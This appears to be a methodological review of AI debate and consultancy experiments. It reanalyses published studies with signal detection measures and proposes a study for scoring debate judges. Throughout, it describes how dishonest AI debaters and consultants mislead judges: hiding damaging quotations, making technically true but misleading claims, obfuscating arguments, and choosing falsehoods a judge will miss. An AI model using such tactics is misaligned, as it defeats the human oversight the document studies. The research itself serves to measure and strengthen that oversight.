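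These numbers may be misleading. Dai and Wang call their measure meta-d', but their formula splits the ratings at a fixed point and subtracts one z value from the other, which gives type 2 d'. In the earlier example, type 2 d' rose by a third when an ideal judge merely became more cautious. Changing the scale can have the same effect. Dai and Wang converted every rating to a position between 0 and 1 and counted it as high confidence if it was above 0.9, or above 0.95 in a second version. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on a 0–100 scale but only 0.875 on a 60–100 scale. Under the 0.9 rule, a model that answered 95 on both scales would therefore be counted as having high confidence on the first and low confidence on the second, even if its knowledge had not changed.

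The clustering of ratings on a few numbers does not depend on that formula, and it is reason enough to look at the distribution of ratings before computing anything from them. The advantage of the 0–20 scale still needs to be tested with the standard fit and on human judges. Until then, researchers comparing people should at least give them all the same scale.

### Confidence after "no"

In experiments on detecting faint images, confidence is usually less informative after "no, nothing was there" than after "yes". Mazor, Friston and Fleming found this in 2020 in an experiment that made detecting a pattern and identifying its orientation equally hard. Unlike someone who sees the pattern, someone who sees nothing has to decide whether they would have noticed it, which also depends on how well they were paying attention. But unequal variances could produce the same result without any special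 difficulty in judging absence, as they did in Maniscalco and Lau's simulation.

When someone checks a claim for mistakes, "true" corresponds to "no" because it means they found none. If the pattern carries over, a confident "false" would deserve more trust than an equally confident "true", but the reverse could hold for someone who looks for supporting evidence instead of errors. Estimating meta-d' separately for each verdict could show which is the case, but with Judge A's accuracy and two confidence levels, a difference of 0.5 between the two values would need at least 1,100 statements to reach significance.

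## 2022 to 2026: What human judges did in debate experiments

None of the main experiments in which people judged debates reports d' or meta-d'. The researchers scored verdicts by percent correct, and confidence by the Brier score, a calibration error or a payment scheme. But some published enough detail to calculate d' and the criterion, and these values change how large debate's advantage looks.

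### Arguments alongside a readable story

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A writer who had read the story argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. A second writer argued for a different answer, and the judge chose between the two.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with the story for each question. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations that writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the story, the quotations and the writers' arguments. The quotations made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. The writers had worked separately, so neither argument responded to the other. A quarter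 of the judges who completed a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, from the same year, added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the better half and gave them five minutes for each verdict. Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. The first payment scheme made it worthwhile to abstain when less than 60% sure, and a later one raised this threshold to 75%.

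| After the second round | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, 60% scheme | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, 60% scheme | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, 75% scheme | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments, 75% scheme | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments again made no significant difference to accuracy, but they may have helped judges recognise their own mistakes. When the stricter payment scheme began, judges who saw only quotations abstained more, giving 8.1 percentage points fewer right verdicts and 3.8 points fewer wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the verdicts they gave up were right. For judges who had read the arguments, the falls were 7.5 and 7.4 points, so only half were right. Judges who abstained at random would have given up about four right verdicts for every wrong one. But Parrish and colleagues found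 no significant interaction between arguments and payment scheme, and the two schemes ran at different times.

### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, the advisers' arguments and any short quotations they chose to reveal. After each round, the judge assigned a probability to each answer and decided whether to continue.

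Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often reused its own quotations.

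Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the stronger GPT-4-Turbo and made it more persuasive. For each turn, it wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the same model, without access to the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched. Debates and consultancies had the same total word limit.

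Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, assigning each answer a probability between 5% and 95%. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment, people who saw only the question and answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

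These successes are consistent with the earlier null results because the experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, for judges who could look at the story themselves. Michael and Khan compared a debate between two advisers with a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time. A debate could easily be better than such an adviser but no better than five minutes with the source.

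### Judges with opposing beliefs

Fictional stories have the advantage that judges start with no opinion about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge a set of 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave a verdict of true or false and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, both before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o.

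| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges switched from a right first verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, but the advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant.

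Rahman and colleagues' data don't establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more. When they tested whether the two groups' advantages differed, the odds ratio was 1.55 with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74, so chance could explain the difference. The interval may also be too narrow because their regression lets judges vary but not claims, just as the interval for the lie-detection data was too narrow when the model left out clip effects.

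### Believing the adviser

A consultancy resembles a yes/no task because the adviser says that one answer is right and the judge accepts or rejects it. A hit is accepting a right answer, and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. A negative c therefore means that the judge leans towards believing the adviser.

Rahman and colleagues break down consultancy accuracy by whether the adviser was right and by whether the judge initially agreed with the adviser. d' and c can be computed from the counts behind those percentages, before and after the advice. Before the advice, "believed" means only that the judge's first verdict matched the answer the adviser was about to defend.

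| | Right adviser believed | Wrong adviser believed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges, before | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| All judges, after | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| Mainstream, before | 63% | 36% | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Mainstream, after | 86% | 71% | 0.52 | −0.83 |
| Sceptical, before | 61% | 42% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| Sceptical, after | 82% | 53% | 0.83 | −0.49 |

The consultancies changed the judges' behaviour a great deal, even though percent correct only went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges came to believe both right and wrong advisers more often, by about the same amount, so c fell by 0.65 while d' stayed roughly the same. The changes in d' are all small enough to be due to chance.

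Mainstream and sceptical judges also compare differently after consultancy on these measures. Their d' values differ by 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.27, so there's little evidence that either group was better at telling right advisers from wrong ones. The clearer difference is that mainstream judges were readier to believe the AI, with a gap in c of 0.33 and a standard error of about 0.13. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because these standard errors treat every session as independent although each judge took part in several.

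Judges can lean toward believing a consultant or toward doubting one. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed about 88% of the honest ones. That gives a d' of 1.43 and a c of −0.46, a lean toward belief. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges believed it 74% of the time when it was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d' of 1.77 and a c of +0.24, a lean toward doubt.

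Much the same group of people therefore tended to believe one kind of adviser and disbelieve another. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied unconvincingly, and that judges who caught it in a lie could be sure which side it was on, while those who didn't remained in doubt. A judge's criterion measured with one adviser may therefore not predict how readily that judge will believe a more skilful one.

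Khan and colleagues don't give separate figures for honest and misleading consultants in their text, but they report that misleading ones caused low accuracy. They found that in 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a misleading consultant. The judge had accepted a claim with no plausible evidence behind it in only 14%. A judge who leans towards belief may therefore not be gullible, because a consultant who hides the damaging quotation can look the same as an honest one.

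### How much of the advantage comes from comparing two answers

A debate resembles a two-alternative task, in which a judge of the same ability scores higher than in a yes/no task. None of the papers corrects for this. The calculation below is new and uses the percentages they report.

If Khan's judges had no bias for or against the consultant, their 78% accuracy in consultancy, treated as a yes/no result, gives a d' of 2z(0.78), or 1.54. If a judge's impressions of the two answers in a debate are also independent, the 88% accuracy in debate, treated as a two-alternative result, gives a d' of √2 × z(0.88), or 1.66. A judge with a d' of 1.54 should be right in 86% of debates, so on these assumptions about 8 of the 10 percentage points between the two accuracies come from the form of the task. The remaining difference in d' is 0.12, which is smaller than its standard error of at least 0.17.

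The first assumption is probably wrong, but correcting it would strengthen the conclusion. If Khan's judges leaned towards believing the consultant as much as the judges of human consultants seem to have, they might have believed 92% of the consultants who were right and 36% of those who were wrong. Their average accuracy would still be 78%, but d' would be 1.76, higher than the value for debate.

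Assuming that the judge's impressions of the two answers are independent is a much bigger problem, because the answers contradict each other. If the impressions have a correlation of −1, the d' for debate is 2z(0.88), or 2.35. If the correlation is −0.5, d' is 2.04. The correlation could also be positive, since a judge in a trusting mood may find both debaters more convincing, and d' would then be below 1.66.

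Another objection is that judges in the consultancies saw both answers in writing and could consider how plausible the undefended one was, so the task was not purely yes/no. The 78% may therefore already include some of the benefit of comparing two answers, in which case the conversion corrects for it twice.

Here are the results for each experiment, with debate's d' calculated both ways.

| | Consultancy: d' | Debate: percent correct | Debate: d' if impressions are independent | Debate: d' if impressions are mirror images |
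|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, human advisers | 1.43 | 84% | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| Michael, GPT-4 | 1.77 | 78% | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Khan, GPT-4-Turbo | 1.54 (assuming c = 0) | 88% | 1.66 | 2.35 |
| Rahman, all judges | 0.67 | 70% | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Rahman, mainstream | 0.52 | 71% | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Rahman, sceptical | 0.83 | 69% | 0.70 | 0.99 |

If the impressions are independent, debate gave judges little or no extra ability to tell right from wrong, except perhaps among Rahman's mainstream judges. If they are mirror images, debate improved d' in every experiment except the one with GPT-4. The mirror-image assumption fits Rahman's debates best, because one debater argued that a single claim was true and the other that it was false, so evidence for one side was evidence against the other. Under that assumption, the average judge had a d' of 1.05 after a debate, the same as Judge A.

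If hearing two advisers makes the question easier, that is a benefit of debate, and 88% is still better than 78% for someone who only wants right answers. The source of the benefit also affects what people should build. If it comes from having a case for each answer, two advisers who never read each other's arguments would do just as well, and the rebuttals would be wasted effort.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) makes this kind of comparison with a language model as the judge. In the paper's "double consultancy" setup, the judge reads two separate one-sided cases for opposite answers.

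| | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate | Two-alternative score predicted from one consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 81% |
| Hard questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% | 59% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the single-consultant score is an unbiased yes/no result and that impressions are independent. On easy questions, the form of the task accounts for nearly all of debate's advantage, and the exchange between the debaters added almost nothing. On hard questions, the second case added 5.3 of the 9 points, and the other 3.7 may come from the rebuttals. People may not show the same pattern, but running the same three conditions with human judges would test this directly.

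AI judges don't always resemble human ones. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a language model judge was right in 76% of debates but only 54% of consultancies. An unbiased judge with that consultancy score has a d' of 0.20 and should be right in 56% of debates, so the form of the task explains very little of the gap. Making consultants more persuasive lowered the AI judge's accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did, at 69.8%. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when they gave it the beliefs and background of their human participants and told the debaters about them.

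In a 2026 experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues, people corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI models did not. Researchers could use verdicts and confidence ratings like these to calculate d' and meta-d' for people and AI systems judging the same debates.

### Confidence after a debate

The papers generally report that debate improves calibration, but some of their measures also improve with accuracy. Khan and colleagues found lower Brier scores after debates than after consultancies and describe this as better calibration. Part of the difference must come from judges being right more often after debates. Judges who always stated their exact overall accuracy as their confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but they would score 0.106 if they were right 88% of the time and 0.172 if they were right 78% of the time.

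Rahman's results hold up better under the same check. The Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Accuracy accounts for only 0.03 of that difference, since the uncertainty term is 0.210 for debate and 0.240 for consultancy. The remaining 0.07 comes from how the judges used their confidence ratings. A score of 0.335 is poor, because a judge who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Judges in consultancies were often very sure of wrong verdicts. (The confidence scale ran from 0 to 100 even though there were only two answers, so some of the error may come from people who used low numbers to mean "unsure" and not "probably wrong".)

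Michael and colleagues used the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts into ten-point ranges of confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each range. The error was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies. Small samples inflate this measure because accuracy within each range varies by chance. If the verdicts were spread evenly over five ranges, perfectly calibrated judges would have an error of about 0.06 with 154 debates and 0.07 with 96 consultancies. Sample size therefore explains little of the difference between the debate and consultancy errors, but it could account for a good part of each.

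Overconfidence lowered judges' scores in that experiment. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 each time the judge chose to continue. Like the Brier score, this rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident errors much more severely. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Stopping at once and saying 50% would have scored −1, so judges did worse than that in consultancies even though they were right 74% of the time. If they had stated 74% on every verdict, after the same number of rounds, they would have scored about −1.0. In debates, stating 84% every time would have scored about −0.75, which is also better than the judges' average. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, hardly better than their overall 84%.

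Khan and colleagues also report how accurate judges were when they were confident. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Since 88% of all verdicts were right, judges had at least 75% confidence in about 69% of their right verdicts and 33% of their wrong ones.

These type 2 rates allow a rough estimate of meta-d' if we treat "the first answer is right" as the "true" verdict and assume no preference for either position. An ideal judge with the same accuracy who was highly confident in 33% of wrong verdicts would be highly confident in about 82% of right ones. The observed rate for right verdicts was 69%, which corresponds to an M-ratio of about 0.68, very close to Judge A's. The factor of √2 cancels in the ratio, so the M-ratio doesn't depend on whether the two impressions are independent.

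This M-ratio is still very uncertain. It is based on about 240 verdicts, only about 30 of them wrong, and a ratio of 0.5 or 0.9 would fit them nearly as well. It also pools 21 judges and 47 questions, so some of the separation probably comes from judges noticing that a question was hard, not that they had made a mistake. Fleming's hierarchical method could estimate the ratio properly from the individual ratings, though each judge gave only about 45 verdicts across all the procedures combined.

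### An adviser who is usually right

Experimenters have consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, but people who use AI systems expect them to be right more often than that. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied open consultancy, in which the consultant defends whichever answer it believes.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered questions better than either could alone. The reanalysis weakens the apparent evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. On a test of factual knowledge, conversations that led to right answers averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers, and people did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered on their own when they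 knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. That strategy raises the team's score without requiring anyone to evaluate the model's arguments, and it would stop working once the model could answer every question the person could.

In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which on its own was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

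In the main experiment, 106 freelancers spent several weeks answering 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

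The lists didn't improve accuracy: people who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't and 75% for GPT-4 itself. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for it. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

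Recchia and colleagues also fitted a mixed model that, unlike Rahman's, allows for differences between questions. The outcome was the log odds of the probability given to the right answer, which combines accuracy with confidence. Its standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants, so the question mattered more than the person judging it, as the clip did in the lie-detection data.

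Percent correct is a particularly insensitive measure in this design. A judge who accepted every answer would be right 75% of the time, while the best possible score is 78% with a d' of 1 and barely above 75% with a d' of 0.5. Recchia and colleagues planned the experiment to detect a difference of about 8 points, so it could miss a useful improvement in d'.

Different judges can also get the same score. A judge who accepted 98% of GPT-4's answers at random would be right 74% of the time with a d' of 0. A judge with no bias towards accepting or rejecting them would need a d' of 1.29 to get the same score. Separate acceptance rates for GPT-4's right and wrong answers would show which judge the participants more closely resembled.

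## 2025 and 2026: The proposal to score debate judges claim by claim

Khan and colleagues' judges gave only about 45 verdicts each, too few to score each judge individually. But a debate contains many assertions, and a judge who rated every one would supply far more data for the same amount of reading. Andreea Zaman, who has a background in cognitive neuroscience, proposed scoring judges this way in a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety.

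In Zaman's design, a judge reads a debate between two AI systems, marks on a slider how true each subclaim seems, and rates how confident they are. The judge then picks the winner and rates their confidence in that choice. Each subclaim is a small trial, so one debate provides many of the verdicts and confidence ratings needed to calculate d', meta-d' and the M-ratio. Judges also explain which subclaims they found suspicious or difficult, in case a cause of error doesn't show up in the scores.

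Zaman presents no data in the post, and also questions whether scoring individual judges helps align AI systems or only helps evaluate the quality of oversight. Evaluation alone would still be valuable, because somebody has to check the assumption about human input in Buhl and colleagues' safety case.

### Corrections to the scoring

Zaman's guide to d' pairs a value of 1 with about 75% correct and a value of 2 with about 84%, but these percentages apply to different tasks. The 75% is roughly right for choosing between two statements, and the 84% for rating statements one at a time. Judges rate subclaims one at a time, so a d' of 1 should be paired with 69% instead.

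The post also equates a high meta-d' with being confident, but Judge A's meta-d' is 0.72 whether "high" means 77% or 99%.

Zaman's guide to the M-ratio has a similar problem. It interprets the ratio in terms of calibration and overconfidence, but the ratio measures neither. The guide describes a ratio of 1 as optimal calibration, about 0.8 as good and typical of experts, and below 0.5 as poor. Zaman adds that a ratio below 0.4 may indicate overconfidence. *How to measure metacognition*, which Zaman cites, separates calibration and overconfidence from metacognitive sensitivity at the start.

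Zaman gives no source for the cut-offs, and the evidence contradicts the one for experts. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) analysed the Confidence Database and found a median M-ratio of about 0.8 among participants with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5. These were ordinary participants in psychology experiments, so 0.8 is a typical score, not a mark of expertise. M-ratio also fell by about 0.08 for each extra point of d', so a fixed cut-off is slightly harder to reach for judges with a higher d'.

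The cut-offs would also be useless for classifying one person from 100 subclaims. Judge A's M-ratio of 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.46, so its 95% interval runs from below zero to about 1.6 and covers every category in the guide. Extreme values are common in short tests. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, Guggenmos found negative M-ratios in 4% of participants and values above 1.5 in another 10%.

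The standard method for fitting meta-d' may add its own error. A conference abstract, *New look at computing meta-d’ for confidence judgements*, reports that when d' is 1.16 and meta-d' differs from it by 10%, the method can estimate the difference as 30%. A judge whose M-ratio should be 0.9 could then score 0.7.

### Who decides whether a subclaim is true?

A researcher needs an answer key before computing d', but people disagree even about what counts as one claim. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition of an atomic fact, the smallest checkable unit of meaning. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three annotators agreed on the set of claims in only 65 of 100 sentences.

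Agreement was better in *VISTA* (2025), where annotators divided an AI assistant's side of a conversation into claims. The average overlap between two annotators' lists was 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the annotators started from software-generated lists that they could edit, which probably made their final lists more alike. For a study of judges, the simplest solution is to fix one list of subclaims in advance and show it to everyone.

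The researcher then has to label each subclaim true or false. The annotators in *VISTA* disagreed with the original datasets' labels in 26.4% of conversational turns. In 86.7% of those cases, they considered a claim unverifiable that the dataset treated as verifiable. A researcher can reduce this kind of disagreement by adding an "unverifiable" label and leaving those claims out of d'.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems report the news, uses a different rule. Its fact-checkers labelled a claim "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and labelled all other claims "true", including ambiguous ones. That rule suits a test meant to catch clear errors, but in a study of judges it would count sensible doubt about an ambiguous claim as a miss.

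Mistakes in the answer key lower every judge's measured d'. If half the subclaims are true and the key is wrong about 10% of them at random, Judge A's measured d' falls from 1.05 to 0.82. A judge who never made a mistake would score only 2.56. The drop is larger when false subclaims are rare. With the same error rate but only 20% of subclaims false, nearly a third of those labelled "false" are really true, and Judge A's measured d' falls to 0.69.

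Clear guidelines and a second opinion can reduce such errors. Wilde and colleagues had at least two specialists label each item in their final test, and a senior expert settled disagreements. For one task, classifying the type of source an AI system cited, better guidelines raised agreement from 0.74 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But agreement about whether a state controlled the source fell from 0.93 during development to 0.69 on new material, so a researcher should measure agreement again on the study's own debates.

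### True but misleading subclaims

Zaman describes d' as the ability to tell truthful subclaims from manipulative ones, but the formula in the post compares true subclaims with false ones. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies the ways language models deceive, and includes technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. For example, a debater could quote a real trial result and leave out that three larger trials found the opposite.

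The choice of definition can change a judge's score a lot. Suppose 10 of the 50 true subclaims are misleading, and a judge rejects all 10 but judges the rest as A does. If the key counts the misleading subclaims as true, those rejections are errors, even though the judge noticed that the subclaims were misleading. The judge accepts 28 of the 50 true subclaims and 15 of the 50 false ones, for a d' of 0.68. If the key counts the misleading subclaims as false, the same answers give a hit rate of 0.70, a false-alarm rate of 0.25 and a d' of 1.20.

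Judges asked only whether a subclaim is "deceptive" might still judge whether it is factually accurate. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a language model classified many deceptive texts as truthful, often giving the accuracy of their claims as the reason. Human judges may not make the same mistake, but a researcher can avoid the risk by asking separately whether each subclaim is true and whether it supports the debater's answer. Each question then has its own answer key and its own d'.

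Omissions are harder to score because there is no sentence to rate. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, warns that counting only plainly false statements misses omissions and false impressions that build up over several turns. In a debate, unlike a consultancy, an opponent can supply the missing fact, which gives judges a subclaim to rate. If the opponent also misses the omission, its effect will show up only in the final verdict.

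### Subclaims from one debate are not independent

A judge who decides early on that one debater is honest may believe everything that debater says. A researcher then learns less about the judge from ten ratings in one debate than from one rating in each of ten debates.

If each debate supplies m subclaims, and being right about one has a correlation of r with being right about another from the same debate, then

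effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 10 subclaims per debate and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 100 subclaims contain about as much information as 27 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation in debates, and 0.3 is only an example. The table shows how the effect depends on the number of debates.

| How 100 subclaims are divided | Effective number if r = 0.3 | Standard error of Judge A's d' |
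|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 100 debates | 100 | 0.26 |
| 2 from each of 50 debates | 77 | 0.30 |
| 5 from each of 20 debates | 45 | 0.39 |
| 10 from each of 10 debates | 27 | 0.51 |
| 20 from each of 5 debates | 15 | 0.68 |

With 10 subclaims from each of 10 debates, the 95% interval for A's d' runs from about 0.1 to 2.0. Adding more subclaims from the same debates barely narrows it, because at this correlation a debate provides no more information than 3.3 independent subclaims, however many it contains.

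In an extreme case, d' might not measure how well a judge evaluates subclaims. Suppose each of 10 debates has five true subclaims, all from the honest debater, and five false ones, all from the dishonest debater. A judge picks the honest debater in seven debates, and in every debate accepts all the chosen debater's subclaims and rejects all the other's. The result is 35 hits, 15 misses, 15 false alarms and 35 correct rejections, the same as Judge A's record. This judge has a d' of 1.05 but made only 10 independent decisions across the 100 ratings and evaluated no subclaim separately.

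Researchers can prevent this by selecting equal numbers of true and false subclaims from each debater. A judge who believed everything one debater said would then have a d' of 0. Honest debaters may not make enough false subclaims, so researchers might have to ask an AI debater to include some minor errors, which makes the debates less natural. Researchers could also compute d' only from the dishonest debater's subclaims, some of which will be true.

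### Debaters choose what to say

In most lie-detection experiments, the researcher selects the clips, and the people in them aren't trying to fool a particular judge. Debaters, by contrast, choose which false subclaims to make, and a good debater avoids those the judge would catch.

Suppose half the false subclaims Judge A sees are clumsy and half are careful, and A rejects 95% of the clumsy ones and 45% of the careful ones. A then rejects 70% overall, as before. If the debater stops making clumsy subclaims, A's false-alarm rate rises from 0.30 to 0.55 and d' falls from 1.05 to 0.40, although A's judgment hasn't changed.

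A judge's d' therefore describes how well that person performs against particular debaters. A developer who measured it early in training might overestimate how well the same person would supervise a system that had since learned to persuade judges. Developers can still compare judges fairly using the same transcripts, because every judge faces the same falsehoods. Including debaters of different strengths would show how quickly each judge's d' falls as the debaters improve, and whether the same judges still score highest.

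An argument's style can also affect judges, whether or not the argument is true. The project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* tests this by giving the same type of argument to one side and then the other, and checking whether the winner changes. Researchers could similarly vary the style of subclaims. If confident wording appears equally often in true and false subclaims, a judge who is drawn to it doesn't get a higher d' as a result.

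### Twenty steps and one error

High scores on subclaims don't guarantee good verdicts. Suppose a debater presents a 20-step argument that fails if any step is false, and exactly one step is false. Judge A rejects the false step 70% of the time, but also rejects 30% of the 19 true steps, or about 6 of them. A step that A rejects has only about an 11% chance of being the false one.

A still has to turn these ratings into a verdict on the argument. Rejecting every argument with a doubtful step won't work, because A would reject more than 99.9% of sound arguments. Counting rejected steps is hardly better, because A rejects an average of 6.4 steps in a flawed argument and 6.0 in a sound one, and chance usually moves the count by about 2 in either direction. This table assumes that half the arguments are sound and that A's errors on different steps are independent.

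| How A reaches a verdict | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments rejected | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any step seems false | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% | 50% |
| Reject if seven or more steps seem false | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Rule only on the step the opponent disputes | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With the best cut-off for the number of rejected steps, A is right about 54% of the time, the same as the average person judging lies. If A also used how doubtful each step seemed, this would rise to about 56% at best. A judge who rejects any argument with a doubtful step would need a d' of about 3.8 and a strong leaning towards "true" to be right 90% of the time.

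The last row shows how cross-examination could help. An honest opponent disputes the false step, and A has to judge only that step. If the argument is sound, a dishonest opponent has to dispute a true step, which A accepts 70% of the time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a mathematical version of this procedure, in which one AI system makes a claim at each step and the other can accept it or stop and dispute it. The judge then rules only on the disputed claim, using a source that answers questions reliably.

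The 70% is optimistic for Judge A because a clever opponent would dispute the true step that A was most likely to reject. An honest opponent may also fail to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can divide an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. The judge would then have to rate 20 steps again. The paper instead proposes that one debater divide the problem into subclaims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true.

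A judge with a low d' on subclaims can still give good verdicts, because many subclaims in a debate are minor. The judge may misread most of them and still recognise the one quotation that settles the question. Researchers therefore need to measure verdicts separately and record which subclaims mattered most.

### A workable study

Most of these problems have practical solutions if each judge sees many debates. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one, so earlier debates couldn't influence later verdicts. That design works for comparing procedures, and accuracy after debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. But one verdict per person gives almost no information about an individual's d' or meta-d'.

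Pooling the verdicts doesn't solve this. Across two of Carro and colleagues' conditions, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were right. Among the 27.6% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right. Assuming no position bias, as in the estimate from Khan's data, these figures give an M-ratio of about 1.3. Pooling different people and topics of different difficulty can raise the ratio, and the high-confidence group contained only about 60 verdicts, so a value above 1 doesn't mean the judges had better than ideal insight into their errors.

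The study needs about 80 debates, each on a different topic and with a known answer. Carro's published debates cover 100 questions but only 10 general topics, so one person couldn't judge them all without carrying knowledge from one to the next. The new study could balance true and false claims across participants and hide the underlying sources from judges, as Rahman and colleagues did. The debates should be short. With three 100-word turns per debater, as in Carro's experiment, a judge can read one in about three minutes.

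The researchers would choose four subclaims from each debate, one true and one false from each debater. At least two people would label them independently, and a third would settle disagreements. If the labelers couldn't settle a subclaim, the researchers would replace it and report how often this happened, since removing disputed subclaims makes the test easier than a real debate.

Every judge would see the same debates, with the order of the two sides reversed for half the judges. Using the same debates would also show whether judges make the same mistakes, which individual d' scores can't show. Two groups could both have an average d' of 1.05 even if the judges in one err on different subclaims and the judges in the other all believe the same falsehoods. The second pattern is more dangerous for training, because an AI system could learn to repeat whatever fools everyone.

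**What to record.** For each debate, the researchers would record:

- which answer the judge favours before reading, and how confidently
- a rating of each subclaim from "certainly false" to "certainly true", with no middle option
- whether each subclaim, if true, supports the debater's answer
- the judge's choice of winner and confidence in it
- which subclaim mattered most to that choice, with Zaman's request for an explanation

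The combined scale replaces Zaman's slider and separate confidence rating. Guggenmos found that the correlation between people's M-ratios in two halves of a test averaged 0.83 when they gave their verdict and confidence together, but 0.51 when they gave them one after the other. These averages come from different experiments, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Reliability was slightly lower when people got feedback on their accuracy, so the researchers should withhold it until the end.

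Rating subclaims might change judges' verdicts by making them read more carefully. A second group should therefore read the same debates and only pick a winner. A third group should rate the subclaims without reading the debates, to show how much of d' comes from prior knowledge.

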